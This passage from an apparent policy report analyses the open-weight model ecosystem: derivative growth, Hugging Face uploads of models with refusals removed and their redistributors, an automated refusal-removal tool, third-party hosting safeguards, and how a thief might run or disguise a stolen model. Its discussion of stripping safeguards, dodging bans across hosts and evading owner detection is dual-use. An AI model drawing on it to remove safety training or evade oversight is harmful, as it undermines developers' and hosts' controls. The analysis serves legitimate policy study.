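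The daily rate roughly fits the totals. Hugging Face's count rose by about 38,000 between its spring and August reports. At the daily rate, that increase would take six or seven months, but the reports came out five months apart, so the spring count may have been a month or two old when Hugging Face published it.

For a single base model, growth is much less steady. Laufer and colleagues plotted the ten largest family trees and found S-shaped curves, in which derivatives appear slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Bhandari and colleagues tried to turn this pattern into a forecast. They borrowed an equation that describes how scientific papers collect citations:

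*c*(*t*) = exp[*λ* × Φ((ln *t* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*)] − 1

Here *c*(*t*) is the total number of fine-tunes *t* months after release, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter *μ* determines how soon the rise comes, and *σ* how long it lasts. As time passes, Φ approaches 1 and the number of fine-tunes approaches exp(*λ*) − 1. A model with a *λ* of 5 would end up with about 147 fine-tunes, and one with a *λ* of 7 with about 1,096.

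The equation worked poorly on the models with the most fine-tunes. The researchers could not fit it to ten of the top fifty, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For many others, it fitted the past data but gave absurd forecasts. The *λ* for Qwen1.5-0.5B was 21.2, which implies an eventual 1.7 billion fine-tunes.

Bhandari and colleagues also applied the method to downloads. From 20 days of data on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, they predicted 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. According to Lambert and Brand, R1 had 24.8 million by May 2026. The S-shape may describe past growth fairly well, but the equation is not a reliable way to predict how far a new model will spread.

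Engagement with a model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's spring review. The review credits this finding to *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, a 2025 paper by Choksi, Mandel and Benthall. Laufer and colleagues describe that paper as a study of conversations among users and contributors, so the six weeks probably reflect how long people discuss a model, and they may use it for much longer.

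The most popular model families stay in use longer. Meta's and Google's models each remained the base for about 10% of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026, although Meta released few models in that time. Thirteen of the Hub's 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, according to The AI Wire, though many of those downloads are probably automated.

No study seems to have measured how long it usually takes for the first compressed or fine-tuned copy of a new model to appear. Kimi K3 had a usable 2-bit copy the day after its release, but it was one of the most anticipated models of the year, and the first copy of a little-known model might take far longer or never appear. The dataset from Laufer and colleagues lists each model's creation date and named parent, so someone could use it to work out typical times. They would have to allow for developers who set up a model's Hub page privately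 before release.

If most of the work on a model comes in its first weeks, volunteers will usually have finished it before anyone documents misuse.

### Widely adapted releases and neglected ones

Few capable open-weight models attract many derivatives. By Lambert and Brand's count, 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Qwen models and 11% on Meta's. Google had about half of the remaining 20%, and the other developers they track shared the rest. Lambert's publication, Interconnects, notes that adoption of models from Z.ai, Nvidia, Moonshot and MiniMax tends to look like "a rounding error".

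These models were capable and in demand. Lambert and Brand also report figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many inference providers. Among the ten open models with the most traffic there, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of tokens in June 2025. Lambert and Brand describe this as heavy use of a few flagship models without a broad set of derivatives. MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the traffic by January but no comparable number of downloads. People mostly used both companies' models through providers instead of on their own machines.

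Differences in permission don't explain the pattern. Meta makes people accept its conditions before they can download Llama, yet Llama accounted for 44% of new derivatives at its peak in August 2024. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face attributes Qwen's lead partly to its permissive licence, along with frequent releases and a wide range of sizes.

Size explains more, because larger models take more memory to fine-tune. Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 bytes per weight. At that ratio, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and would need about 5.4 terabytes, or 68 H100s. Low-rank adaptation reduces the requirement, but the processors still have to hold the original weights. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track.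 In February 2026, people downloaded six small Qwen3 models about as often as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

DeepSeek's own solution was to distil R1 into smaller models. One of these, built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as R1. It counts as a Qwen derivative, although people presumably downloaded it for the reasoning ability it got from R1. A large model can therefore spread some of its ability through smaller models that aren't counted as its derivatives.

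Models of similar size also differ widely, so size can't be the whole explanation. To compare them, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads a certain number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model in the same size class at the same age. A score of 1 means the model has matched the tenth-ranked one.

| Model | Size class (billions of parameters) | Score after 7 days | Later score |
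|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 100–250 | 19.2 | 20.3 after 180 days |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 100–250 | 17.0 | 11.0 after 60 days |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 100–250 | 4.2 | 0.8 after 90 days |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | over 250 | 5.9 | 7.4 after 90 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | over 250 | 1.6 | 9.6 after 90 days |
| GLM 4.7 (Z.ai) | over 250 | below 1 | below 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | over 250 | below 1 | below 1 |

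The two Z.ai models are the most useful comparison because they came from the same developer a few months apart. GLM-5 scored many times higher than GLM 4.7. Early scores don't always predict later downloads. DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1 while Lambert and Brand were tracking it, but by late May 2026 it had 16 million downloads, the fourth-highest total in its class, so it must have caught up later. The scores measure only downloads, and Lambert and Brand don't publish derivative counts for individual models. Their report therefore doesn't show whether gpt-oss-120b, which had twenty times as many downloads as its rivals, also had twenty times as many fine-tunes.

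The comparison still shows that publishing weights makes outside work possible but doesn't ensure that much of it happens. Qwen's 151,448 derivatives are a poor estimate of what a thief loses by keeping a model secret, because people built most of them on small models that few thieves would bother to steal. A stolen frontier model would probably be closer in size to DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3, and models of that size attract few public fine-tunes even when anyone can make them.

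Even a few derivatives of large models may matter a great deal. Most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire. Companies with their own data centres built these models, but each counts as one derivative, the same as a hobbyist's experiment.

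## Copies with the refusals removed, and who redistributes them

Some of the derivatives on the Hugging Face Hub are models altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that anyone who can change a model's weights can undo its refusal training with enough work. Most users don't need to do that work, because other people publish the results. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, studied who makes and spreads these modified models.

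### Counting modified models

10a Labs searched the Hub for models with the refusals removed that were published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 accounts already known for publishing many such models. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant, leaving 12,360 uploads. Of these, 3,471 were originals, meaning models whose uploader had deliberately removed the refusals, and 8,164 were compressed copies of modified models. The rest were 547 merges and 178 datasets. There were about 2.4 compressed copies for every original.

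No human checked GPT-5's labels. 10a Labs ran it once and did not measure its error rate. Fairly small errors would change the result: the true average is 2.0 if GPT-5 mistook 400 originals for copies, and 2.8 if it mistook 400 copies for originals. The study also counts uploads, so someone who posts three attempts at modifying the same model adds three originals. Its supply-side data cover only the Hub.

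Two earlier studies used other methods. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the Hub for words that uploaders use to advertise missing safeguards and found 8,608 models from 1,303 accounts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained software to infer from a model's description and ancestry whether it is unrestricted. For example, if someone fine-tuned an unrestricted model on harmful text, the result probably lacks refusals too, even if its description doesn't say so. The software classified 11,598 of 17,104 candidates as unrestricted.

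Journalists have reported simpler counts. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that over 6,000 models on the Hub are labelled with the name of one removal method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted models with any of three tags.

| Source | Count | Date of count | What it includes |
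|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | September 2025 | Text-generating models that match the search terms |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets published since January 2024 |
| WYSU | over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models labelled with one method |
| Stokel-Walker | over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags |

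The counts used different definitions and search methods. Growth can't explain the differences between them, since the earliest count is nearly the largest. Lin and colleagues' broad definition includes base models such as Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral released without safeguards, and their data goes back to 2022. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also finds fiction-writing models that may never have had their refusals removed. The journalists' counts miss any model whose uploader used a different label.

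Many models on these lists still refuse some requests, despite their labels. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models their software had picked out, and these answered 69% of harmful prompts, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. Using different prompts, Sokhansanj found rates of 80% for 20 modified models and 19% for five unmodified ones.

In all three studies, compressed copies make up most of the supply. They account for 66% of the uploads that 10a Labs found and 75% of those that Lin and colleagues found. At least 54% of the models in Sokhansanj's data include GGUF files.

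### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs calls people who remove refusals producers, and people who compress and repost the results redistributors. It found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of producers did both. It saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Redistributors take what producers have posted publicly.

Removing refusals and compressing models take different resources. Until recently, removing refusals took some understanding of how a model works internally, and a person could do it once and stop. About 61% of producers published only one modified model. Compressing models for other people mainly takes storage, bandwidth and a set of scripts. The same scripts work on any model the runtime supports, so someone who has set this up for one model can do it for thousands.

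Redistribution is much more concentrated than production. The top 22 producers made 31% of the originals, while three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest account posted 2,905 copies, or 36% of all compressed copies. It has a public request page, with about 3,000 discussions, where people can ask for a model in a size they can run. The second-largest posted 936, choosing models by keywords similar to those researchers search for. The third posted 364, and its owner claims to belong to the largest account's team, so the three accounts may be two operations.

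It is less clear whether these accounts specialise in modified models. 10a Labs reports that such models make up 80% of the largest account's output, 74% of the second's and 6% of the third's. But the third account has published more than 26,000 models, and its 364 modified models are only 1.4% of that. 10a Labs may have calculated these percentages from its search results instead of each account's full output. In that case the 80% is probably too high as well, and the largest redistributor may be a service that compresses models of all kinds, including modified ones.

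The number of copies per original also varied widely around the average of 2.4. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each. Everyone else's originals averaged 1.9 copies.

Downloads are even more concentrated. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads and twenty received 85.8%. (The study's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, but that would be 65 accounts, which can't have received less than the top twenty did. 10a Labs repeats the mistake.) The 8,608 models were downloaded 43.1 million times in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular unmodified model.

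Sokhansanj also reports that quantized models received only 10.1% of downloads, and concludes that users prefer uncompressed ones. This conclusion is doubtful, because one account received 21.5% of the downloads, and 10a Labs ranks that account as the largest redistributor of compressed copies. Sokhansanj assumed that a model was uncompressed unless its labels gave a level of compression, which probably counted many compressed copies as uncompressed. The conclusion also fits poorly with Longpre and colleagues' finding that repackaging accounts receive a large share of downloads.

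### What remains after a removal

A compressed copy is a separate upload under a different account, so it stays online when Hugging Face or the producer deletes the original. Deleting all 192 originals from that much-copied producer would leave about 1,800 copies online, in the formats that most home users want.

Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for their 11,598 models and found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on at least one. Nearly all of those were on ModelScope or OpenCSG, both Chinese sites. Lin and colleagues explain that many smaller platforms copy models from Hugging Face to make their own collections more attractive, so a model can spread to a second site without anyone specifically choosing it.

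10a Labs argues that because redistribution is concentrated, action against a few redistributors would affect availability more than action against producers. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's account disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, which removed 11% of the known compressed copies from the site. 10a Labs says copies of these models persist elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many of the 936 removed models have an equivalent under another account.

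Even if none did, most of the originals would presumably still be available, and someone else could easily compress them. To make a modified model hard to find, a host therefore has to remove both the original and its copies, and keep looking for new copies.

Hugging Face doesn't seem to have tried this on a large scale. According to Lin and colleagues, its moderators acted only when users reported a model. Casper and colleagues note that sites with so many models can struggle to find the ones that break their rules. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. He argued that Nvidia's purchase of the company makes enforcing its content policy more important.

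### The effect of one automated tool

In late 2025 a developer released a free program that removes a model's refusals automatically. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November. Producers had published about 89 original models a month with refusals removed, by any method, over the previous 22 months, and published about 338 a month over the next four and a half.

This is the clearest available measure of what a shared tool adds when access to weights stays the same. Most of the models that people downloaded in November to remove their refusals had also been available in October, but removing refusals then took a working knowledge of a model's internals and some programming. The new program reduced the job to a single command.

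The tool doesn't account for the whole increase, however. It made 55.5% of the originals published in November and 54% of those in the first quarter of 2026. If its share was about 54% throughout, output from other methods also rose:

| | Monthly average, January 2024 to October 2025 | Monthly average, November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals made with the tool | 0 | about 183 |
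| Originals made in other ways | about 89 | about 155 |
| All originals | about 89 | about 338 |
| New producers | about 29 | about 92 |

The tool therefore accounts for at most about three-quarters of the increase, unless people also used it for models they didn't label as its work. That is quite possible, since about 21% of all originals carry no sign of how their producers made them, and another 17% are labeled with a method but not a program.

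The last row of the table comes from 10a Labs' statement that the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Those are running totals, which can only go up. At the old rate of about 29 a month, the total would have reached about 770 by March 2026 without the tool. About half of the tool's users published only one model, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. The tool's users averaged 4.6 models each.

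Developers also kept releasing new open-weight models during those months, and each release gives producers something new to modify. Sokhansanj found that earlier jumps in the number of modified models followed major releases, and that growth slowed in 2025, when there were fewer such releases. A shift towards Chinese models is a less likely cause. Their share of the uploads that 10a Labs tracked rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, but that was before the tool existed, and the share has been between 43% and 51% since. The Hub's general growth was too slow to explain much. The stock of originals grew by more than three-quarters in four and a half months, while the number of public models of all kinds grew by a little over half in the year to August 2026.

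The study's method may also exaggerate the change. A 22-month average hides any rise within those months, so output just before the tool appeared may have been well above 89. Some older models had probably disappeared from the Hub before 10a Labs looked, which would make the early counts too low. If the tool's users put its name in their models' names, a keyword search will also find their work more easily than other people's.

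The figures for November avoid some of these problems. If 132 originals were 55.5% of that month's output, the total was about 238, and people using other methods made about 106. That is close to the old average of 89, so output had probably not risen much by the time the tool arrived, unless many experienced producers switched to it at once. This is good evidence that the tool roughly doubled the supply in November. Output from other methods rose to about 170 a month only later, and 10a Labs' data can't show whether this came from new base models, the publicity around the tool or unlabelled use of it. The evidence therefore doesn't justify crediting the tool with the whole increase from 89 to 338.

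The number of compressed copies seems to have grown more slowly than the number of originals. Uploads of all kinds peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. Subtracting 338 originals leaves at most 1.6 to 2.2 copies for each new original, compared with 2.4 over the whole period. Redistributors may have needed more time to catch up, or may have seen little reason to compress another version of a model they had already posted.

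More originals don't necessarily mean more effective use. About 41% of everything 10a Labs found has between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and someone who already has one unrestricted model of that size gains little from a hundred others. The growth in applications built on modified models also began in mid-2025, before the tool appeared. The monthly total matters even less to a secret thief, who needs only one copy without refusals. The tool would help the thief only if it worked on the stolen model, in which case the thief would no longer need to recruit someone who could remove the refusals by hand.

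The tool may also outlast the models made with it. Its developer told NPR, in the report WYSU carried, about working to keep the tool publicly available in case sites such as Hugging Face take down the modified models.

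## Hosting by companies other than the developer

People who lack the hardware for a large open-weight model can still use it through an inference provider. The provider downloads the weights, runs them on its own machines with software such as vLLM, and gives customers an API or a chat window. The provider needs no agreement with the developer unless the licence requires one. It chooses which version of the model to run, how much to compress it, the maximum input length, whom to serve and which requests to block.

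Customers usually pay by the token, which spreads the cost of the machines across everyone who uses them. At the early-2025 prices that Solaiman and colleagues collected, the processors needed to run a quantized Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000. The same money would have bought 12.5 billion tokens of output from a hosting company, and three million tokens would have cost about $48.

### Who hosts open-weight models

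Large cloud companies host open models alongside their other services. According to Hugging Face, Microsoft runs models from the Hugging Face Hub on its Foundry Managed Compute service. Smaller cloud companies also host open models. Hugging Face (2025) announced that the French company Scaleway would serve gpt-oss, Qwen3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 3 to users of the Hub.

Other companies specialise in running models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, gauges the market mainly by three startups, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. According to Hugging Face, Baseten's catalogue includes Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2. Most hosts concentrate on well-known models like these, but Featherless advertises more than 6,700 language models, about 0.2% of the Hugging Face Hub's repositories, and aims to host every public model on the Hub by the end of 2026. Taken literally,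 that target would include the thousands of models with their refusals removed.

A routing service runs few or no models itself and passes each request to a company that does. OpenRouter, the best known, lists over 500 models and 80 providers. The customer picks a model, and OpenRouter uses live measurements of the providers to pick one. Hugging Face sent requests for language models through its own router until 16 November 2026, when it switched to OpenRouter's (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). Anyone with a Hugging Face account can now call any open-weight model on the Hub that a provider serves, without downloading it.

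### How much traffic open models carry

Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz. The share has probably grown since. On a similar service, Vercel's AI Gateway, open models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). In the week ending 22 November, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. This figure only approximates the share for open models, because some Chinese models are closed and some open models come from elsewhere.

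OpenRouter's total has grown so fast that its website seems to be out of date. The site lists over 300 trillion tokens a month, but the weekly total of 210 trillion comes to about 900 trillion a month. The 2025 study covered a little over 100 trillion tokens in total.

Routing services handle only a small part of hosted use. Lambert reports that Fireworks announced in November 2026 that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers had customised. That is more than 280 trillion a week for only part of Fireworks' business, and it exceeds what OpenRouter handles for all models, open and closed. Lambert has not seen Amazon or Microsoft publish separate figures for open models, so the amount they handle appears not to be public.

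The models that people use through hosts differ from the ones they adapt. In the year to November 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and Qwen's 5.6 trillion, although Qwen has far more derivatives. Hosted demand also changes faster. Lambert and Brand found that, among the ten open models with the most OpenRouter traffic each month, Chinese developers' share of traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because no Llama model was still in the top ten, yet people went on making derivatives of Llama. A customer of a routing service can switch models by changing a name in a program, whereas someone who has fine-tuned a model has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one.

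Token counts don't measure how many people use a model, because a program that rereads a long document at every step can use more tokens in an hour than a person chatting does in a year. The counts also don't measure how many users of hosted models could have run them on their own machines, though probably very few could have for models the size of DeepSeek's or Kimi K3.

### Which safeguards remain

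Only the safeguards inside the weights move automatically to another company's machines.

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Another company's service | A private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Present | Present, unless the host or a customer alters the weights | Present until the user removes it |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | The developer's | The host's, if it has any | Only what the user installs |
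| Monitoring | By the developer | By the host, if it chooses | None |
| Account bans | Cover the developer's service | Cover one host | None |
| Withdrawal or correction | The developer decides | The host decides | The user decides |

The tests by Lin and colleagues and by Sokhansanj showed that a model refuses most openly harmful requests even when its host adds no filters. But users can get around some refusals by rewording their requests.

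*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that customers who fine-tune a hosted model can weaken its refusals by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. Some of the 40 trillion tokens Fireworks handles each day may come from models with weaker refusals than the developer intended. The host's controls can still work on such a model because they run outside the weights.

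Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can publish filters along with its weights, but that anyone with access to the model can trivially turn them off. A host's customers can only send requests. Nobody requires the host to install filters, but if it does, its customers will find them as hard to turn off as filters on the developer's own service.

The developer's own service is not always the better example for other hosts to follow. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but according to Özcan and colleagues, they focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for dangerous abilities. A host outside China that leaves out a Chinese developer's filters may remove political censorship as well as protection against misuse.

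Any ordinary host can monitor requests, since their text has to reach the machine that runs the model, but hosts may not look at much of it. OpenRouter records the time of each request, the model and provider, the number of tokens and whether the model used outside tools, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, who did not see any prompts. OpenRouter's software also sorts about 0.25% of prompts and replies by topic, such as programming or role-play. At that rate, if someone sends 100 prompts, there is a 22% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. The results can show what people use models for, but they aren't linked to individual customers, so they can't be used to identify anyone misusing a model. OpenRouter and its providers may also run other checks.

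A ban has less effect when many companies sell the same model. In late 2025, 23 providers on one Chinese comparison service offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1, so a customer banned by one could try 22 others. A routing service could block the customer from all the providers it uses, but the customer could still try to buy from those providers directly.

Withdrawing a model that other companies host is hardest of all. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way because people were already downloading it more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI published a corrected version, each host would decide whether to switch.

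Hosts have commercial reasons to keep offering older models. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that customers kept using older Qwen and DeepSeek models after newer ones came out, and suggest that a business that has tested its software with one version is reluctant to switch.

### Tests of the same model on different hosts

Li and colleagues compared hosts using data from AI Ping, the comparison service they work on, for the last three months of 2025. They define a hosted model as a combination of eight things:

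*S* = (*v*, *p*, *π*, *W*, *C*, *L*, *R*, *t*)

These are the model version, the provider, the rules for sending requests, maximum input length, price, speed, reliability and the time of measurement. Prices mostly stayed close to the developer's, but speed, input length and error handling varied a lot. Li and colleagues calculate that choosing the best host for each request would have cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with buying from the developer, and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. They did not establish that the hosts' answers were equally good, and they have an interest in showing that choosing among hosts is worthwhile. Still, their figures suggest that outside hosts can improve on the developer's service as well as copy it.

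The paper's introduction mentions "safety wrappers" as one way hosts differ, but none of the eight terms in its scheme covers them. A host that blocked harmful requests would show up only indirectly, perhaps as less reliable.

A second group, at the Chinese company Tencent, looked at whether hosts serve the model faithfully. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, send a host the same restricted prompt many times, count how often each answer comes back, and compare the proportions with a reference. They use a version of a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

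divergence = sum over all answers of *P* × ln(*P* ÷ *Q*)

In one common form, *P* is the share of the reference's responses that give a particular answer, and *Q* is the share of the host's responses that give it. Suppose the reference answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the host answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.09. Identical proportions would give zero. With a limited number of requests, the proportions will differ a little by chance, so Wu and colleagues subtract the divergence that chance would produce.

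They also had hosts generate long texts, 20 times on each of seven routes, and found that the worst runs differed more from the reference on some routes than on others. Heavy compression, a faulty template or altered weights could each cause this. The measures don't distinguish between these causes or show how a host handles harmful requests.

Neither study was designed to compare refusals. To compare them, a tester could send the same harmful prompts to several hosts, to the developer's service and to an unaltered copy of the weights on the tester's own machine. If the local copy answered a prompt that a host blocked, the likely reason would be the host's filter. Testers can't do this with a closed model, because they have no copy without the developer's filters. The test results would also be better evidence than usage policies, since a company can prohibit misuse in its terms and do nothing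 to detect it.

### Venice.ai

Some companies sell access to models modified to remove their refusals. The most commercially developed example in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* is Venice.ai, which offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio. Many are ordinary models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to which Venice resells access, while others are explicitly "uncensored".

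Venice commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of models with the refusals removed, to modify a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Venice reports that the result refuses 2.2% of requests. This figure isn't comparable with the rates that Sokhansanj and Lin and colleagues measured in other modified models, because each used different prompts. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored text models and $0.50 for one meant for role-play. It also sells a modified version of a Z.ai model, made with the automated tool that appeared in late 2025.

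The commissioned model soon spread beyond Venice. Redistributors who also handle hobbyists' models posted 73 compressed copies of it on the Hub for free, about thirty times the average for a model with its refusals removed. 10a Labs concludes that action against these redistributors would affect both commercial services and hobbyists. The effect on Venice would be limited, however, because it could keep serving its own copy if every public one disappeared.

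10a Labs also found 77 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use Venice's API or the commissioned model. They include chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. The count doesn't separate projects that send requests to Venice from those that run the model themselves, so it doesn't show how much Venice's hosting contributed.

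Among all 1,643 applications in the study, running models locally seems more common. About 43% mention Ollama, a program that downloads models and runs them on the user's own computer. But the sample consists of public code, much of it written by people who can already program, so it would not include customers who only use a hosted chat window.

Hosting can also be much less formal. The applications include 110 that connect to the messaging service Telegram, mostly so that people can talk to a modified model through a bot. This lets one person with a suitable computer serve many people who have never installed a model, and there may be no company for a regulator to approach.

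### Duties on hosts

The best-known rules for powerful models depend on how much computing went into training them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ until the government revoked it. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that neither these thresholds nor the UK's voluntary code covers running a model after training. A company doesn't cross a training threshold by hosting someone else's weights, though other laws may apply to it. China's 2023 rules come closer to placing a duty on hosts because they cover services.

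Two other policy decisions left the matter largely to developers. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

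Ansari examines what regulators could ask of hosts instead, starting from earlier work on cloud companies. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require these companies to check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, as banks check theirs. Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies could also secure models, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. Ansari argues that the same companies could do much of this when customers run models, but that it would be harder. Training involves a few large customers and takes a long time, while hosts receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Checking individual requests also intrudes much more on privacy, and the records would be a risk, as the October 2026 break-in at Fireworks suggests.

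Ansari rates twenty possible measures and finds that at least one major provider already uses the technology behind fifteen of them. The rating doesn't require that the technology would satisfy a regulator or stop a determined opponent. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, using evidence from four companies; a second person rated seven of the measures and agreed on five. None of the twenty was adequate against a state that runs models itself.

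### Easier access and a point of control

Hosting increases effective use more directly than anything else in the ecosystem, because the user needs neither hardware nor technical skill. It also puts a company between the user and the model, and that company can keep records, refuse requests and answer to a court. Which effect is larger depends mainly on the size of the model.

A host has little control over how a small model is used, because people it turns away can run a compressed copy on a good home computer, with the refusals removed if they like. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that efficient open-weight models have made regulation through cloud companies partly obsolete. The argument is persuasive for small models but much less so for models like Kimi K3, which most people can use only through a host. Hosts' decisions therefore matter most for the most capable open models.

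Control would still depend on the least careful host. If twenty companies filter requests and one doesn't, people intent on misuse can find that one. A rule in one country would push some of them towards hosts elsewhere, though they would lose time and perhaps pay more. Casual users are the most likely to be put off, and they also gain the most from hosting.

### What a thief could use instead

A secret thief can't offer a stolen model through a reputable host, because the host would need to know what it was running and customers would have to hear about the model before they could buy it. Giving the model a false name might not be enough. The owner still has the original and could compare its answers with those of a suspicious service, using methods like the one Wu and colleagues developed to catch unfaithful hosts. Their test needs only the service's replies. Fine-tuning the stolen copy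 would make the match harder to recognise, but the thief couldn't be sure it had worked.

Private hosting could give a thief some of the benefits of commercial hosting. A small group could share one set of machines using the same free server software that commercial hosts use, if that software supported the stolen model's architecture. Members could use the model through a messaging bot without learning how to run it themselves. The group would still have to split the cost of the hardware, which would sit idle much of the time with so few users.

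A host in a country unwilling to act against the theft could serve more people and recover more of the cost. But each new customer would make discovery more likely, and a service that advertised would soon stop being secret. These limits matter little to a state with its own data centres, which could run the model for thousands of its own staff without needing an outside host to agree.

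## How far public tools would serve a stolen model

If only a thief has a model, nobody else can post compressed copies or fine-tunes of it. But the software and methods for making them are public, and some would work on a model that the tools' developers have never seen. How much of this a thief could use depends on how closely the stolen model resembles open ones and on what else the thief took.

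### What access to the weights allows

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied what researchers do with weights that they can't do through a developer's service. They searched for well-cited papers that named one of eight families of open models, such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. Among more than 500 papers, they found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights, counting a paper twice if it turned up for two families. They also reviewed 137 papers that used closed models, and sorted everything into eight kinds of use.

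| Use | What researchers do | Needs the weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a particular task | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Study the model's internal workings | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Make the model smaller or cheaper to run | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Change it in other ways, for example to handle longer texts | Yes | 16% |
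| Continued pretraining | Add general knowledge from large amounts of text | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Join models, or parts of models | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Test how the model runs on different machines | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Send requests and study the replies | No | Not counted |

Researchers using closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Miller and colleagues had to run a separate search to find eight papers that fine-tuned one, and all eight used OpenAI's service. In mid-2025 that service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data unless a customer asked for more, and it offered only a few settings. A thief would not face these limits and could in principle do everything in the table.

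The researchers in the study had public software and one another's methods as well as the weights, so the study doesn't show that weights alone are enough. At least seven papers in the sample used the same 2022 algorithm for handling long texts with less memory. Unlike a frontier model, most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and could run on one processor or a small cluster.

### Runtimes and unpublished architectures

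Most of the work in a runtime isn't specific to any model. Since 2024, llama.cpp has kept its code for different kinds of hardware separate from its code for different models. By March 2026 it supported 17 kinds of hardware, according to Lee and colleagues. The median number of accepted changes was 40 for a kind of hardware and five for a model family. By that measure, someone who needed one of each would find the 40 hardware changes already made and have five left to make for the model.

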